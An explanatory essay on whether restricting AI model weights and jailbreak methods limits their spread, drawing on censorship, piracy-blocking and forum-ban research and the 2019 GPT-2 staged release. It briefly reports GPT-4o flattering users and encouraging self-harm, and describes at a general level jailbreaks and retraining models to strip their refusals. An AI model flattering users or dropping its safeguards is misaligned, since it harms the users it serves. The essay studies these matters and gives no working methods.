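# How restrictions on AI model weights and jailbreak methods affect their spread

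## The question, the kinds of restriction and how spread is measured

Developers, hosting sites and governments restrict AI models by limiting who can obtain a model or learn a method for getting round its safeguards. Some developers never publish a model, or publish it in stages. Hosting sites delete files, and governments have debated bans. Other measures target jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

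Restricting a model or jailbreak method may mean that fewer people get it, or that they get it later or from somewhere else. A restriction may also increase the spread by drawing attention to something most people had never heard of. Diffusion means the spread of a model or method, counted in copies, downloads, derived versions or users. Whether restrictions reduce diffusion is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because the most convenient figures were not designed for that purpose.

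### Weights and jailbreaks

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful responses. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run and change the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. The common label "open source" usually overstates what is released, because most developers keep the training code and data private.

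The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets people use the model through a website or an API (a way for other software to send requests). Every request passes through the developer's system, so the developer can filter it, block the sender or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from a single site.

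A publisher who regrets an open release can stop further downloads from the original page if the hosting site cooperates, but copies already downloaded remain on other people's machines. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that people who hold these copies can pass them on by peer-to-peer sharing, which sends the file directly from one user's computer to another. A copy that someone other than the publisher uploads again is called a mirror. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release, an asymmetry that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat as a defining feature of the problem.

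People who have a model's weights can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The result is usually called an uncensored model, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of such text models already in circulation. Retraining a large model takes skill and computing power, but Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

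A jailbreak works through a model's input and doesn't change its weights. It often spreads as text, which is easy to copy, but it can stop working. Developers collect successful attacks (one initiative gathered more than 60,000) and train the model to resist them, while attackers look for new ones. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse. A patch reaches every user of a hosted model at once, but only those users of a downloaded model who choose to install it. A jailbreak may therefore circulate widely long after it has stopped working on the service it was written for, whereas a file of weights works for as long as somebody has a machine to run it.

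### The restrictions, in the order in which they act

Withholding a model's weights is the only restriction that takes effect before any outsider has a copy, and it prevents that model from spreading unless the weights are stolen or leaked. It does much less to stop a given level of capability from spreading, because other developers release their weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

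Staged release means publishing smaller or weaker versions first and larger ones later, or widening access to one model step by step. The developer uses the interval to watch for unexpected uses and to improve the safeguards. Tse and colleagues give the release of GLM-5.3 as an example from 2026: vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations. (Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, is one of the two organisations behind their framework, so this is partly a developer's account of its own conduct.)

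Under a gated release, people can download the weights only after registering, accepting terms or getting approval. This works only if nobody who downloads the file shares it. Kapoor and colleagues consider such limits difficult to enforce or verify, and cite Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked in 2023. Licence terms can forbid certain uses by people who already have the file. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply, but a malicious user can ignore the terms.

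Later still, a publisher can withdraw a public model by deleting it. A host can go further and ban a model or a whole category of models, including copies that third parties upload. The host must be able to recognise these models, and Casper and colleagues note that large platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. A legal ban can bind publishers, hosts and users, but only within one jurisdiction, and weights cross borders easily. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later, according to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

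Once copies are circulating, all of these measures work by friction, meaning the time, skill, money or risk that a restriction adds to getting something. The same friction may stop a casual user but barely slow a determined one.

Jailbreaks can be restricted at several stages. A researcher who discovers one can leave the working details out of the published paper. If the method gets out anyway, a platform can close the forums where people trade it. The company that runs the model can ban accounts that use the method and patch the model. Withholding details and closing forums limit who learns the method. A banned user still knows it and may open another account or turn to an open-weight model, which no company can switch off. Only patching makes the method useless, and it does so only on the patched model.

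### Four measures of spread

The most direct measure is the number of available copies, counted as sites or pages that offer the file or posts that contain the prompt. A search for public copies misses private ones, and may miss those shared peer-to-peer or in closed chat groups. The count is also a poor measure of how many people have the file or prompt, since many mirrors may have no visitors and a single surviving mirror can supply everybody.

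Downloads are the usual measure of spread because Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes them. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request to certain files, by default a small configuration file that accompanies the weights. A request can therefore count as a download even if it only asks for information about that file. The standard figure also counts repeated downloads by the same user separately, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Counts of unique downloaders come with a paid add-on.

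Much of the repetition is automatic. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that old models had implausibly high download totals. One cause was automated testing. Each time vLLM, a program for running language models, tested itself, it downloaded OPT-125M, a small, dated model that hardly anyone used. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For some analyses, they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. The one-year cutoff suits research on which models are popular, but it would hide continued downloads of a banned model, which researchers studying restrictions need to measure.

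Other errors make download counts too low. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open language models, notes that a company can download a model once, serve it to any number of customers from its own machines, and be counted as one download. Hugging Face's totals also leave out torrents (files shared peer-to-peer) and traffic through other hosts, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. This matters here because banning a model from Hugging Face pushes people towards channels that nobody counts.

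A third measure is the number of derived versions, which are models that other people have made by modifying the original. Lambert and Brand find them through a label on each model's page that names its parent. They leave out versions with five or fewer downloads and files that merely repackage a model for home computers, but a burst of spam in June 2024 got through their filter. Unlabelled versions are not counted, and somebody who has modified a forbidden model has a good reason to leave the label off. Longpre and colleagues consider it legitimate to credit a derived version's downloads to either the modified model or its parent. For a withdrawn model this choice can decide the result, since the original's page may show no downloads while its derived versions are still widely downloaded.

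Actual use is what most people care about, but it is the hardest to observe because a model run on a private computer leaves no public record. The usual substitute is data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and publishes how much text each one processes. Lambert and Brand had its figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's data but preferred download counts, arguing that the service's user base and range of models are limited and that its figures favour models with no API elsewhere.

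Different measures can give very different results for the same family of models. In Lambert and Brand's data, Meta's Llama models had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, and 11% of new derived versions in February were still based on them. Their share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic, however, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in January 2026, although the zero may mean only that they had dropped out of the top ten. Lambert and Brand maintain that the available measures show the same broad trends, which seems right for comparisons between countries, but for a single restricted model it is safer to look at several measures.

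### Four outcomes, and what would have happened anyway

A restriction can have four outcomes. In suppression, fewer people ever obtain the restricted material than would have without the restriction. In delay, about as many people obtain it, but later. In displacement, activity moves to another place instead of ending. In backfire, or the Streisand effect, the material spreads more than it would have without the restriction. These outcomes can occur together. For example, half the users of a banned model might give up and the other half move to a mirror.

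Each definition compares what happened with what would have happened without the restriction, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show. In an invented example, a model has 1,000 downloads a week until its host bans it, and mirrors then supply 1,500 a week. If interest would otherwise have stayed level, the ban backfired. If the model was new and would have reached 3,000 a week, the ban halved its spread. A fall in downloads is just as ambiguous, because most models lose users to better ones anyway, often within a year.

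The outcomes also need different data. To distinguish delay from suppression, a study has to run long enough to include people who adopt the model or method late. A study that stops after a month will record both as suppression. Measuring displacement requires figures from the places people moved to and an estimate of how much those places would have grown anyway. A claim of backfire needs evidence that the restriction itself caused the extra interest, since restricted models and methods tend to be ones that were already attracting attention.

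Kapoor and colleagues apply the same approach to harm. They assess marginal risk, which is how much open models add to the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. Their framework has six steps, in which the analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Their own provisional analysis of the models of early 2024 found a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws and a considerable one for sexual images of real people made without consent.

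Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow a hypothetical baseline, such as the same model behind an API, which is the comparison needed to study restrictions. Bengio and colleagues point out that the baseline also moves, so if each release is compared only with what is already public, each may look harmless while the total risk rises. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of. A restriction can also reduce spread without reducing marginal risk much. Cutting the number of users by 90% does little for safety if the dangerous users remain or can easily get an equally capable model.

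### Awareness, desire and access

It helps to have a simple account of how one restriction can push in two directions. The following is this text's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a finding from the literature:

users = population × share aware × share of those who want it × share of those who succeed in getting it

In a hypothetical population of one million, 5% have heard of a certain model (50,000 people), 20% of those want it (10,000), and 60% of those who want it get it (6,000). A host then bans the model, and newspapers report the ban. Awareness triples to 15%. Among people who have heard of the model, the share who want it rises from 20% to 24% through reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that a person feels is being taken away. Among those who want it, the share who get it falls from 60% to 20%. The model now has 1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.24 × 0.20 = 7,200 users, 20%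 more than before the ban, even though 80% of the people who want it fail to get it, up from 40%.

If access falls to a tenth instead, 6% succeed and there are 2,160 users, 36% of the number before the ban. In both cases, publicity and reactance together multiply demand by 3.6, so the ban reduces use only if it cuts access below 1/3.6, or about 28%, of its earlier level.

Publicity can raise awareness less when a thing is already well known. If half the population had already heard of the model, awareness could at most double. Even if it did, with the same reactance and access cut to a third, use would fall to 80% of its former level. On this account, restrictions are likely to backfire mainly when the thing restricted is obscure and remains fairly easy to get.

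The formula is crude in at least two ways. It treats the shares as independent, but people who first hear of a model through news of its ban may want it less than enthusiasts who already knew of it, or may be less able to find it. It also describes a single moment, but access tends to recover as mirrors appear, while public attention fades. A ban could therefore reduce use in its first week and increase it by the third, or the reverse.

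## What research on censorship and bans had found before AI

Before anyone restricted an AI model, researchers had studied how bans affect people's awareness of banned material, their desire for it and their access to it. Their evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from studies of internet censorship in China, court-ordered blocks on piracy websites and the closure of online forums.

### Reactance, curiosity and sharing

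The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, explains that under this theory, doing the forbidden thing is one way to regain a threatened freedom. An order from an authority should provoke more reactance because it puts more pressure on people to comply. The theory applies only to people who had the freedom, or thought they had it, and who notice the threat to it.

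George Loewenstein, an economist, argued in 1994 that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. A ban can create such a gap because people may infer that there is something worth hiding. This can happen even if they had no previous interest in the subject and have lost no freedom.

If reposting a file takes almost no effort and earns the poster some standing in a group, a few volunteers can produce many copies even when no more people want the file than before. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that in 2010 the US government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, and activists responded by setting up hundreds of mirrors of the site.

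These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If one developer withdraws a public model and another announces a model but never releases it, reactance should be stronger for the withdrawn model, because people had been free to use it. Curiosity may be stronger for the unreleased one, since no outsider knows what it can do, and it should fade once somebody publishes a good description. Users can share copies of only the withdrawn model, and it should spread most if the file is small and has an active community around it. If the developer removes the model and hardly anyone notices, there should be little reactance or curiosity, although a user who finds a dead link may still repost the file. A well-publicised ban on something popular can trigger all of these mechanisms at once, so they are difficult to tell apart outside a laboratory.

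### Experiments with forbidden things

In 1973 the psychologists Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold told students that someone had censored a speech they were due to hear. The censorship made the students want to hear the speech more and moved their opinions towards the speaker's position. Reactance could explain this, but so could curiosity, because the students had just learned that somebody considered the speech worth censoring. The experiment measured only what the students wanted and thought, not how much trouble they would have taken to get hold of the speech.

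Later experiments tested warning labels, which discourage people from using a product without taking it away. The forbidden-fruit theory predicts that a warning makes the product more attractive by provoking reactance, while the tainted-fruit theory predicts that it makes the product less attractive because people believe it may harm them. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested both predictions in 1996 using violent television. Bushman later wrote that warnings attracted more viewers than labels that only described the content, especially if the warning came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt, 2012) cites an overview in which age ratings and content warnings made media more attractive to children aged 8 to 17 but may have put off younger ones.

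Bushman's 1998 experiment measured behaviour as well as desire. He told 360 students that they were helping to evaluate cream cheese, and offered them full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free versions. One group of 120 saw labels giving the percentage of calories from fat. Another saw the same information with a warning from the Surgeon General that fatty food increases the risk of heart disease. The last group saw no labels. The students rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to taste each cheese, then chose one to eat.

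Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese slightly more than those who saw only the fat content, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They did not want it significantly more than students who saw no label, so at most the warning cancelled the deterrent effect of the fat information. Both labelled groups chose lower-fat cheeses than the unlabelled group, and their choices did not differ significantly from each other.

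Bushman interprets the ratings as a sign of reactance, but he did not measure whether the students felt their freedom was threatened, because he feared that asking would reveal the study's purpose. On the gap between desire and behaviour, he suggests that a warning can change what people do if a reasonably satisfactory alternative is easy to get, and his students had two other cheeses in front of them. Survey answers about whether a ban makes people want something more may therefore predict very little about how many will go and get it.

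### The Streisand effect and the bans nobody remembers

In the best-known case of censorship backfiring, the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million in February 2003. His online collection of thousands of pictures of the California coast included one of her house. Jansen and Martin report that people had downloaded the picture six times before the lawsuit, including two downloads by her own lawyers. In the following month, people downloaded it more than 420,000 times. A court dismissed the case that December, and in 2005 the blogger Mike Masnick named this kind of backfire the "Streisand effect".

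The picture was obscure and remained available while newspapers around the world reported the case, and censorship is most likely to backfire under those conditions. Jansen and Martin also discuss the less obscure case of Martha Payne, a Scottish schoolgirl whose local council banned her from photographing her school lunches for her blog. The council reversed the ban after an outcry, but the blog had already received 3 million hits in two months, so it is hard to say how many readers the ban added.

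Jansen and Martin argue that censorship backfires mainly because it causes outrage, and that whether it backfires depends on what the censor and the censor's opponents do. Censors can reduce outrage by hiding the censorship, discrediting the target, presenting the events more favourably, using official channels that give an appearance of justice, or intimidating and rewarding the people involved. Opponents can counter each of these tactics, above all by publicising the censorship. In 2009, for example, the commodity trader Trafigura obtained an injunction that stopped newspapers from reporting a parliamentary question about toxic waste or mentioning the injunction itself. *The Guardian* reported that it was unable to publish a question asked in Parliament. Twitter users identified the question overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday.

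The main weakness of this literature is selection bias. Jansen and Martin point out that a collection of Streisand effects has no control group, because it leaves out the attempts at censorship that worked. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts backfire, and newspapers report all 10 but only 2 of the other 990. A reader who counts the stories will conclude that 83% of attempts backfire, when the true figure is 1%.

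Jansen and Martin try to correct for this by looking at censorship that did not backfire, at least for a long time. Activists and journalists had published information about Echelon, a surveillance programme run by the United States and four allies, for decades, but most of the public knew nothing of it until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Even in these cases, the secret eventually came out. Researchers cannot find the most successful censorship, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate of backfire from case histories. Jansen and Martin's impression is that the powerful side usually wins, and they note that schools and workplaces ban many things without any fuss.

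### Small obstacles in China

Field studies that start from a restriction and measure what follows avoid much of this problem. China is unusually well suited to them because its system for blocking foreign websites, often called the Great Firewall, is extensive but can be bypassed. Users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer in another country. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) found more than a dozen such tools on offer in 2015, some free and the most expensive $25 a month.

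The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that censorship can work well even when people can get around it. People online are impatient, so a small increase in the time or money needed to reach something can greatly reduce how many people bother, particularly if they do not notice that censorship is the cause. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for avoiding censorship, likewise notes that people can still obtain blocked information but that the added difficulty has large effects. On this view, a slow connection may work better than an error message, because it discourages people without alerting them to censorship that might make them angry or curious.

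A rough comparison in Hobbs and Roberts (2017), *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, suggests how large this effect could be. They estimated from location-tagged posts that about 0.026% of mainland China's internet users posted on Twitter on a given day in 2014, when the Firewall blocked the site. In Hong Kong, where it did not, the share was about 1.7%, or 65 times as high. The two places have much in common in language and culture, and people in both could use Chinese alternatives to Twitter. But they differ in many other ways, so the small cost of a VPN cannot explain the whole gap.

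Chen and Yang tested how much of the gap was due to friction by removing it. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get round the Firewall. They gave two-thirds of the rest, chosen at random, 18 months' free use of one of the best tools available, which took less than a minute to set up. Of those who received the tool and nothing else, only 53% activated it, despite six reminders. In the same study, 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week, so the students were not simply ignoring free offers. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the tool regularly read foreign news sites, which means that fewer than 3 in every 100 students given the tool became regular readers of those sites.

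The researchers also tried to get some students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out that these often reported sensitive events differently from the Chinese press, but reading did not increase. They then offered $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes based on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, and reading rose sharply. After the payments ended, these students still spent 4.4 more minutes a week on the site, or 425% more, than students who had only received the tool. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

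The failure of the newsletters counts against a simple version of the curiosity theory, in which people seek out anything they know someone is hiding from them. These students knew the information existed, had been told it differed from what they normally read, and could get it for free. They became interested after reading some of it. All the encouraged students received the newsletters before the quizzes, so the newsletters may have helped the quizzes to work. Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the low take-up, partly because most users of the tool visited pornographic sites with it even though they knew it logged their activity.

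A new ban had a different effect. In April 2016, during the experiment, the Chinese government blocked *The Economist* after it criticised the country's leaders. Chen and Yang report that students who realised this spent significantly more time reading the magazine. They already had a tool to get round the block, so the ban could increase their interest without making access harder. This fits reactance, since the students had lost a freedom. But the block also drew attention to particular articles, and the students who noticed it were probably the ones who followed the magazine or the news most closely.

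### When a block sends people elsewhere

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, a photo-sharing service that millions of people used every day. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with locations in mainland China. The average number of different people posting each day in this sample fell by 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376, so there was no Streisand effect for Instagram itself.

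The other 53% had to be using a VPN or something similar. Some already had one, but many did not. VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the 6th in a day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that users of one discussion forum were at times posting several new guides to VPNs every minute. The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests that habit and friendships kept them there. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that roughly 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram, but this relies on guesses about how many users post each day and how many tag their location.

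With a VPN, these people could also reach sites that the government had blocked for years. The number of new Twitter accounts in the mainland sample rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Twitter use in Hong Kong showed no similar jump, although interest in the protests should have been at least as great there. Almost 80% of the accounts that the newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, but within about a day the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Firewall blocked, including ones on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, received about 160,000 more views on 29 September than in the preceding week.

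Hobbs and Roberts describe a gateway effect, in which a ban leads people to acquire a tool or join a network so they can keep using one thing, which then gives them access to other banned things they had not been looking for. Unlike the Streisand effect, it requires neither anger nor curiosity about the ban, and use of the newly banned thing falls. They expect it mainly when a ban is sudden, the banned thing has no good substitute and the risk of punishment for getting round the ban is low. They suggest that China may have avoided the effect with Google by slowing it down for years before blocking it completely in 2014.

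*COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that the pandemic also led more people to get round the Firewall. Since governments often tighten censorship during a crisis, a rise in circumvention after a ban may be partly due to the crisis. The lack of a jump in Hong Kong makes this explanation less likely for the Instagram block, but many reports of backfire lack such a comparison.

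People who get round a ban may also spread what they find, but Chen and Yang found that this effect was modest. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about a sensitive event correctly if her roommate regularly read foreign news and knew about the event. The researchers calculated that this was far too little to inform most students, partly because students who already had access tended to know one another. They could not observe transmission beyond roommates, and telling a friend about the news is different from posting a file that thousands of strangers can download.

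### Blocking one piracy site, or 19, or 53

British court orders provided a test of how much the scope of a ban matters. In 2012, courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They added 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The films stayed online, and viewers could still use a VPN, a copy of a blocked site at a new address, or a different piracy site.

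Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three waves. Almost everyone in the country faced the blocks, so there was no control group, and the researchers compared people by how much they had used the blocked sites beforehand. If the blocks changed behaviour, heavy users should have changed most and people who had never visited the sites hardly at all.

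Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. Its users visited other piracy sites and VPN sites more. After each of the larger waves of blocking, total piracy fell among the affected users, and their use of paid legal streaming rose by 7% to 12%. The 2014 wave also led to new paid subscriptions.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the effort of finding and learning to use another site. Someone who loses one piracy site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens may have to search for an unfamiliar one, work out how to use it and risk downloading malicious software. A legal subscription then starts to look like less trouble. Large waves may also persuade people that the authorities are serious. The courts added each new set of blocked sites to the earlier ones, so the study cannot show how many sites must be blocked before blocking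 starts to work. Legal streaming was also growing in Britain during these years, which may have made it easier to give up piracy in 2014 than in 2012.

The effect of a measure also depends on whether it removes the files or only a route to them. Danaher and colleagues contrast two earlier shutdowns. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and two studies found that closing it increased sales of the biggest films. Kino.to, a German site, only collected links to films stored elsewhere. After the authorities closed it, new link sites appeared and total piracy did not fall. Continuous removal may also work. One study they review found that e-book sales rose when a company searched for pirated copies and had them taken down and dropped from search results.

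Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) notes that the researchers followed users of blocked sites for only three months after each wave of blocking, so they could not tell how long the effects lasted. Some of the reduction in piracy may have been a delay while people found new sites. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, an earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose that their research initiative received gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, a film industry group with an interest in the results. They state that nobody outside had any editorial control, and a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted their finding that blocking the most popular site did nothing for legal services.

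### Closing a community

Closing a forum removes a meeting place as well as the material on it. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned several communities for harassment, including one devoted to mocking fat people and another to racism against Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, examined more than 100 million posts and comments to see what happened to the members. More of them stopped using Reddit than the researchers would have expected without the bans. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the communities they moved to did not become significantly more hateful.

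This is good evidence that the ban worked within Reddit, but it reveals little about the people who left. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the independent websites their members moved to after Reddit took action against them. Both communities had fewer active users, newcomers and posts after the move, but r/The_Donald's remaining users showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation in their language. This may be a success if the aim is to limit the total amount of harmful material, but it is less clearly one if the worry is what the most committed members will do.

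### From websites to files and prompts

When a host deletes a widely copied model, it closes one route but leaves other hosts and comparable models available, much as the British courts left other routes open in 2012. The piracy studies suggest that users will mostly switch to these alternatives, and that use is more likely to fall if several hosts act at once and keep removing new copies. Deletion should do more against an obscure model with few copies elsewhere, because it may remove the source itself, as the closure of Megaupload did.

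Someone who watches pirated films or uses Instagram through a VPN has to keep getting round the block, whereas someone who wants a model's weights has to succeed only once. A ban will therefore probably have less effect on weights than on websites once people have had time to download the weights. However, the files can be very large and need suitable hardware, which is an obstacle even without a ban. Jailbreak users, by contrast, have to keep returning to wherever people exchange new prompts, because patches stop the old ones from working. Closing a forum may therefore do more lasting damage to the exchange of jailbreaks than deleting a page does to the spread of a model.

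Whether substitutes help or harm depends on what people switch to. The British courts wanted pirates to move to paid streaming, but a person who can't get a banned model may switch to another open-weight model that is just as dangerous. Substitutes should at least weaken the gateway effect, since fewer people will look for a way round the ban. The gateway effect may be stronger for a model with unusual features and a devoted following, because its users might follow it to a less strictly moderated host and find many other restricted models there.

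Reactance and outrage may carry over to AI less reliably. Many of the famous backfires involved a powerful censor and a sympathetic victim, and similar public anger seems unlikely over the closure of MrDeepfakes, a site for fake sexual videos of real people. Still, a small community of enthusiasts can strongly oppose a ban that everyone else supports, and a few of them are enough to keep mirrors online. Withholding something from the start should cause less reactance than taking it away. A researcher who leaves the working details of a jailbreak out of a paper, as some do with software flaws, takes nothing away from readers, although learning that a working method exists may make them curious.

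Most of these studies count users, viewers or posts, so they mainly describe ordinary people. The Instagram users who got around the block were those most attached to the service, and the same is probably true of people who seek out a banned model. If those people include the ones who make and publish uncensored models, a ban could deter most users but do little to reduce the supply.

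## 2019: GPT-2 in stages and the withdrawal of DeepNude

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but did not publish the full model. In June the anonymous makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it a few days after putting it on sale. Both decisions attracted a lot of publicity, and in both cases other people released copies. A public copy of the full GPT-2 took six months and a lot of computing power, whereas copies of DeepNude were circulating within days.

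### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 could continue a few lines of text for a page or more, often convincingly. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. On 14 February OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

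OpenAI staff told Shevlane, in interviews for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the decision was also partly symbolic. They expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to caution before it mattered. They also knew that Google was working on similar models and wanted to speak first.

In May OpenAI released a larger version and began to call its approach staged release.

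| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It timed the releases partly according to what others could already do. In May, for example, it judged that many groups could train a model as good as the one it was about to release, so withholding that model would achieve little.

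The press paid far more attention to the withheld model than to the published one. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an article urging the laboratory to release the model, describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase absent from OpenAI's announcement. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the general reaction was amazement and concern, but academic language researchers were mostly hostile. Many of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

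### Who copied it and who held back

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Several companies held back even though they disagreed with OpenAI or had a commercial reason to publish. Hugging Face, which favoured open release, promised not to publish a larger model before OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for OpenAI's staff. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and released only the code. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

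University researchers were harder to coordinate. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. They published the training code and the smaller models, and sent the largest to researchers who asked for it by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, checked applicants by searching their names on Google. This was a very weak form of gated release, but the team kept the largest model off the open internet until September.

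In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. In passages quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he says he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project. Google had given him free use of its computers, which he valued at about $43,000. OpenAI's staff talked to him for an hour about how people might misuse the model, but he still intended to publish. He changed his mind after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he argued that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built a truly dangerous model. Leahy did not want to become famous for undermining that habit.

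Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be worse than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, so publishing it would have given malicious users nothing new. That makes his decision not to publish weaker evidence of restraint, though he believed he knew how to fix the copy and thought it might help others trying to build a better one.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its half-size model, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a model roughly as good as the full GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The students had no experience of language modelling, and they argued that if they could do it, many others could too. They had adapted Grover's code, so the partial release of Grover had made it easier for them to publish their model in full.

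The $50,000 figure for the cost is uncertain. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that the project had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted because the first of its ten attempts was the best. He thought someone prepared to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000. An ordinary spammer would still have needed money, patience and some technical skill, or a sponsor.

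In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that gave users more control over the style and content of its text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and the senior staff member admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### What the delay was worth

The public waited 189 days, just over six months, for a downloadable equivalent of the full GPT-2, and the official version came 75 days later. Compared with publishing everything in February, Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. If OpenAI had announced nothing, the copies might have taken longer, since Leahy reckoned that the code it released was about 80% of what he needed.

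A delay can reduce harm even if everyone who wants a model eventually gets it. Suppose a hypothetical model would do one unit of harm each month it was public, until a better model replaced it 24 months after it was announced. Releasing it immediately would cause 24 units of harm, while releasing it six months later would cause 18. The delay reduces harm because the replacement arrives on the same date either way. If the replacement also came six months later, the delay would only postpone the harm.

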